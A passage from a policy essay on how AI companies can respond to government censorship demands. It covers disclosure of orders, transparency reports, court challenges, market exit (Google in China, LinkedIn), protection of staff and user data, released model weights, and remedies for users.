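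The company could still display a general warning that the service leaves out some information because of local law, without revealing any particular government order. If the government bans that too, the assistant can openly decline to discuss the subject without giving a reason, and the company can publish an explanation abroad. These options are worse than a specific notice, but they don't mislead anyone.

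A government might also forbid open refusals and require answers that leave things out without saying so. China's technical standard already pushes developers in this direction by limiting how often a model may refuse certain political questions. Complying with an outright ban would require the company to deceive its users, so it should decline to offer the service in that form.

### What governments and companies disclose

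In 2026 the Oversight Board asked 16 government agencies in five countries about their dealings with AI companies. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

The Board asked each agency whether it had contacted companies to obtain users' prompts or the model's responses, to have a model produce or withhold specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal justification, data and examples. No agency provided the information.

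| Country | Agencies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6 | No such information or no relevant policy |
| Germany | 1 | No such information or no relevant policy |
| India | 4 | Three had no information or policy; the Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property |
| South Africa | 1 | No formal response |
| United Kingdom | 4 | The Home Office and the regulator Ofcom had no information or policy; the science ministry cited the cost; London's Metropolitan Police had no policy and would not confirm or deny holding the rest |

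Some of these agencies may never have contacted an AI company, and others may have done so by telephone and kept no record. India's technology ministry was among those reporting no information or policy. This is a little surprising given its 2024 advisory to AI companies, but it may not count a general advisory as a request. The Election Commission's reply is stronger evidence of contact, because an agency with no dealings with AI companies would seem to have no trade secrets to protect. But it may have claimed the exemption without checking. It confirmed its refusal when the Board appealed.

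According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the model's responses, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. Neither company's figures show what a government wanted a model to say or leave out. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. The policy describes how OpenAI evaluates these requests, including their impact on human rights, and says it may inform users unless the law prohibits this.

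Publishing the number of government demands would help, but less for AI than for social media, because a single demand to change a model could affect millions of answers rather than one post. A useful report would therefore list the country, legal basis and subject of each demand, whether the company changed the model or only a filter, and which users were affected. It could include a few test questions so that outsiders could check the company's account. It should also count informal requests, because omitting them would give officials a reason to prefer them.

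Membership in the Global Network Initiative only partly fills this gap. Every two years, independent assessors review each member's policies and some of its cases, and the coalition's board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts. The coalition publishes an overview but keeps the individual assessments confidential. Confidentiality may help companies speak frankly about dangerous governments, but users can't tell how their own assistant's developer did.

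### Going to court

Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017 and the discussion site Ekşi Sözlük in 2023. Both became accessible again after the country's Constitutional Court ruled that blocking an entire site violated freedom of expression. The same reasoning could help xAI challenge the order to block Grok's whole account. It would be less useful against orders that target single posts.

The Wikipedia case took two and a half years. If a company complies while its case is pending, as X usually does in Turkey, the government gets most of what it wanted even if it eventually loses. If a court restored İmamoğlu's account only after an election, he would still have been without it during the campaign.

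Companies also lose court challenges to government orders. In June 2023 an Indian court rejected Twitter's challenge to a series of blocking orders and fined it 5 million rupees. In September 2025 the same court ruled against the company, now called X, in a case about a government portal for sending takedown orders. The Global Network Initiative accepts that challenging every order is neither practical nor desirable.

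A lawsuit can be worthwhile even when the company expects to lose, because the government has to state its reasons and journalists may be able to read them. This works only where courts are independent enough to demand reasons, so a company has more options after an order from a Turkish or Indian court than after one from a Saudi ministry.

### Refusing to build, and leaving

Google has tried several of these options in China. In 2006 it launched a censored search engine, google.cn, which told users when it had removed results. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers had targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and announced it would stop censoring results. Two months later it began redirecting users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, whose results China's filters could still block.

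Google stopped censoring search results when it left China, but Chinese search didn't become any freer. Google's market share fell from about a third before it left to roughly a fifth by the end of 2010, while the share of its Chinese competitor Baidu rose to about three quarters, according to the research firm Analysys.

In August 2018 *The Intercept* revealed that Google was building another censored search engine for China, known as Dragonfly, which would exclude results about human rights, democracy and protest. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over such projects. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Employees could influence Google in a way that users in China could not, but only because someone leaked the plan. A company may need fewer people to train a national version of a model, which would make a leak less likely.

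LinkedIn entered China in 2014 and agreed to censor content so that it could give Chinese professionals access to its network. In October 2021 its owner, Microsoft, announced that it would close the Chinese version, citing "greater compliance requirements". Microsoft replaced it with a jobs app that had no social feed, then closed the app too in 2023. LinkedIn's early concession did not satisfy the government permanently, so a company that agrees to a modest restriction should expect further demands.

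In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the Global Network Initiative says that following its principles may get a service blocked, and that some members think they can do more for human rights by staying in difficult countries. The coalition leaves the choice to companies, but wants them to consider whether their product could endanger or empower users there, in both the short and the long term.

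One reason to stay is that a limited service can be better than none. Staying also gives the company some chance to challenge orders and expose them, and leaving can harm people who depend on the service. But a company that leaves stops taking part in the suppression, stops lending its reputation to censored answers, and no longer risks facing a worse demand. It may also find it easier to refuse another country's demands if it is known to have left one, though Google's later plans for Dragonfly show that such a reputation can be lost.

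Companies that want to stay often argue that a more compliant rival would replace them. Baidu's gains support this, but companies can use the argument to excuse almost anything, because a worse rival nearly always exists. The argument is most persuasive when the company's version is clearly better than the rival's, for instance because the company tells users when it has left something out. It is weaker for AI than it was for search, because downloadable models give some people another option. In many countries the likely replacement is another American assistant, so if the large developers all insisted on written orders and notices, a government would gain less by switching between them.

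A company can also stay in a country but limit what it offers there. The Global Network Initiative points out that different services in the same country carry different risks, so a developer could sell a programming tool where it won't offer a general assistant, or switch off one feature. Staying is easiest to defend while the company can tell users that it withholds information and can protect their conversations from the police. It would also help to decide in advance which demand would make the company leave, because that decision is harder once the market is profitable.

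### Danger to staff and users

The Global Network Initiative asks companies to always seek to protect the safety and liberty of their personnel. Staff can be at risk in democracies too. In 2016 Brazilian police held a Facebook executive overnight because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drug case. A company that needs local staff can make sure they have no power to carry out an order, though this protects them only if the police believe it.

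Users may be in more danger. AI companies may keep prompts, conversation histories and inferences about the people who wrote them, and users often tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine (Abdalla, 2026, in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). The police can also ask a company to identify whoever entered a particular prompt. Abdalla describes a narrow request of this kind in the United States that helped to solve a child safety case. Thai police could use the same method to look for anyone who requested a flyer about the king.

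If a company complies by filtering, and its filter logs each blocked question next to the user's name, it also produces a list of people interested in forbidden subjects. The company should log as little as possible about blocked political questions, since it can't hand over records it doesn't have, and should store what it does log outside the country. Yahoo's Beijing office could identify Shi Tao to the authorities because it had access to his details. If local law requires a company to keep such records, the company has a strong reason not to offer political answers there at all.

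### Downloadable models and government customers

Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't recall them or any restriction it trained into them. The safest course is to release weights without country-specific restrictions and add those only to the company's own service. If the released weights already contain a restriction, publishing the training examples that produced it would help others remove it. Independent groups have already removed restrictions from DeepSeek-R1.

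Once a developer releases a model's weights, a government can also add its own censorship without asking. The Global Network Initiative expects a company to use its "best efforts" with partners it doesn't control. A developer can put conditions in the licence, but a foreign ministry faces little risk if it ignores them. The developer is much less responsible for a version the government censors itself than for one the developer builds to order.

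When a government is the customer, it can write a restriction into the contract instead of imposing it by law, as the UAE may do with OpenAI. The company then can't claim that the law left it no choice, and it loses only the contract if it refuses. The most relevant of the coalition's rules is therefore the ban on voluntary agreements to limit users' expression. That ban would be a much stronger objection to restrictions on a public information service than to restrictions on a tool for civil servants.

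The company has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could insist on terms that require public disclosure of who commissioned the assistant and what it leaves out, and that allow independent tests. The Global Network Initiative advises governments to keep a public inventory of the AI systems they use and to apply the three-part test to restrictions in national AI projects. A government that wants its assistant to hide things is unlikely to follow this advice voluntarily, so the advice is more useful as a contract term.

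### What a user could get back

Like the UN Guiding Principles, the Global Network Initiative calls for a complaint procedure and a remedy for harm that a company caused or contributed to. When an assistant refuses a request, the user could be offered a human review and the missing answer, if the company can lawfully give it. An Australian who was refused a flyer about the King of Thailand should be able to get both. A user in Thailand might get only an explanation that names the law behind the refusal.

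If an assistant gave slanted or incomplete answers, the company could correct it and tell the people who had asked about that subject. Finding those people requires records of who asked, which conflicts with keeping few records of political questions. A public correction with examples of the old and new answers avoids this problem, though fewer of the affected users will see it.

Money can help after serious harm, but Yahoo's example isn't encouraging. Yahoo settled with Shi Tao's family in 2007 and created a fund for imprisoned dissidents, but Shi stayed in prison until 2013. In 2017 several former prisoners sued, alleging that most of the fund's $17 million had gone to other things.

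Users can sometimes take the state to court themselves. In Cengiz v. Turkey (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of three Turkish legal academics who had challenged a block on YouTube, although the blocking order was not addressed to them. They had used the site actively in their work and had no equivalent source. A researcher or journalist who relied on an AI assistant could make a similar argument against a Turkish order to block it. The argument would be much harder to make about a single fact that the assistant left out. A ruling can also come late, as it did in Cengiz, which the Court decided five years after the block had ended.
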